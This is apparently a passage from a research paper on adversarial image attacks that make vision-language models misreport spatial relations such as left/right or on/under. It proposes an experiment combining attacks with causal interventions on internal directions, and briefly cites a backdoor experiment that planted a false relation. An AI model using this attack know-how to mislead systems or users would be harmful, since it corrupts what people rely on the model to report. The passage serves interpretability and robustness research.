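An attack that passes the controls for a relation attack shows that a particular change to the picture can make the model misreport a relation between objects it still names. This result doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for relations, or that the relation disappeared from its vectors.

Asking the question in both directions would help show whether an attack has reversed the relation or only made one word more likely. Suppose the cup is to the left of the laptop. If the attack has reversed the order, the model should place the cup to the right of the laptop and the laptop to the left of the cup. Both answers are false, but they are consistent with each other. If the attack has only made the word "right" more likely, the model may answer "right" to both questions. Models also make this kind of mistake without an attack. *Where Do Vision-Language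 Models Get Left and Right?* reports that, in three models, 64% to 93% of errors stayed the same when the two objects in the question were swapped.

A failed relation attack is even weaker evidence. The model may represent the relation robustly, but it may also be guessing the right answer from the objects' names, or the attack may be too weak. The attack could also have changed the relation in the visual vectors without changing the answer to the prompt tested.

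An experiment that combines an attack with an internal intervention could separate these explanations. Researchers would start with What'sUp photographs and an open VLM, and keep only questions where the model's answer changes correctly when the objects are rearranged, to remove cases where it was guessing. They would then attack the pictures to make the model report a false relation, chosen to differ from the answer it gives for a grey picture, and keep the successful attacks after which the model still names both objects.

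Next, they would use clean pictures to find the internal direction that separates "on" from "under", as Wang and Xu did for the quarters of a picture. They would measure where the attacked picture's vectors lie along this direction, both in the visual tokens and at the words in the question that name the objects. Finally, they would restore the clean value along this direction in the visual tokens and leave the rest of the attacked vectors alone. The explanations predict different results:

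| What the attack did | Relation in visual tokens | Relation at the object words | Effect of restoring the visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased the relation, so the model guessed | unclear | unclear | corrects the answer |
| Replaced it with a false relation | false | false | corrects the answer |
| Left it intact but kept it from being read out | true | unclear | none |
| Made the decoder override it | true | true | none |

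If the attack replaced the relation, copying only the false value into a run on the clean picture should also produce the false answer. A random change of the same size should not produce that answer, and the model should name both objects correctly in every run.

The intervention is necessary because a readout can change with the answer without causing it, just as rationales often changed with answers under attack. A readout trained on clean pictures may also be inaccurate on the unusual vectors that an attack produces. An intervention can provide causal evidence, as in Chang and colleagues' backdoor experiment, where replacing one global-context vector removed the false relation while both object vectors stayed the same. In a VLM, the relevant information may not lie along a single direction, so if restoring one direction has no effect, researchers would have to try larger groups of vectors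 before ruling out the visual tokens.
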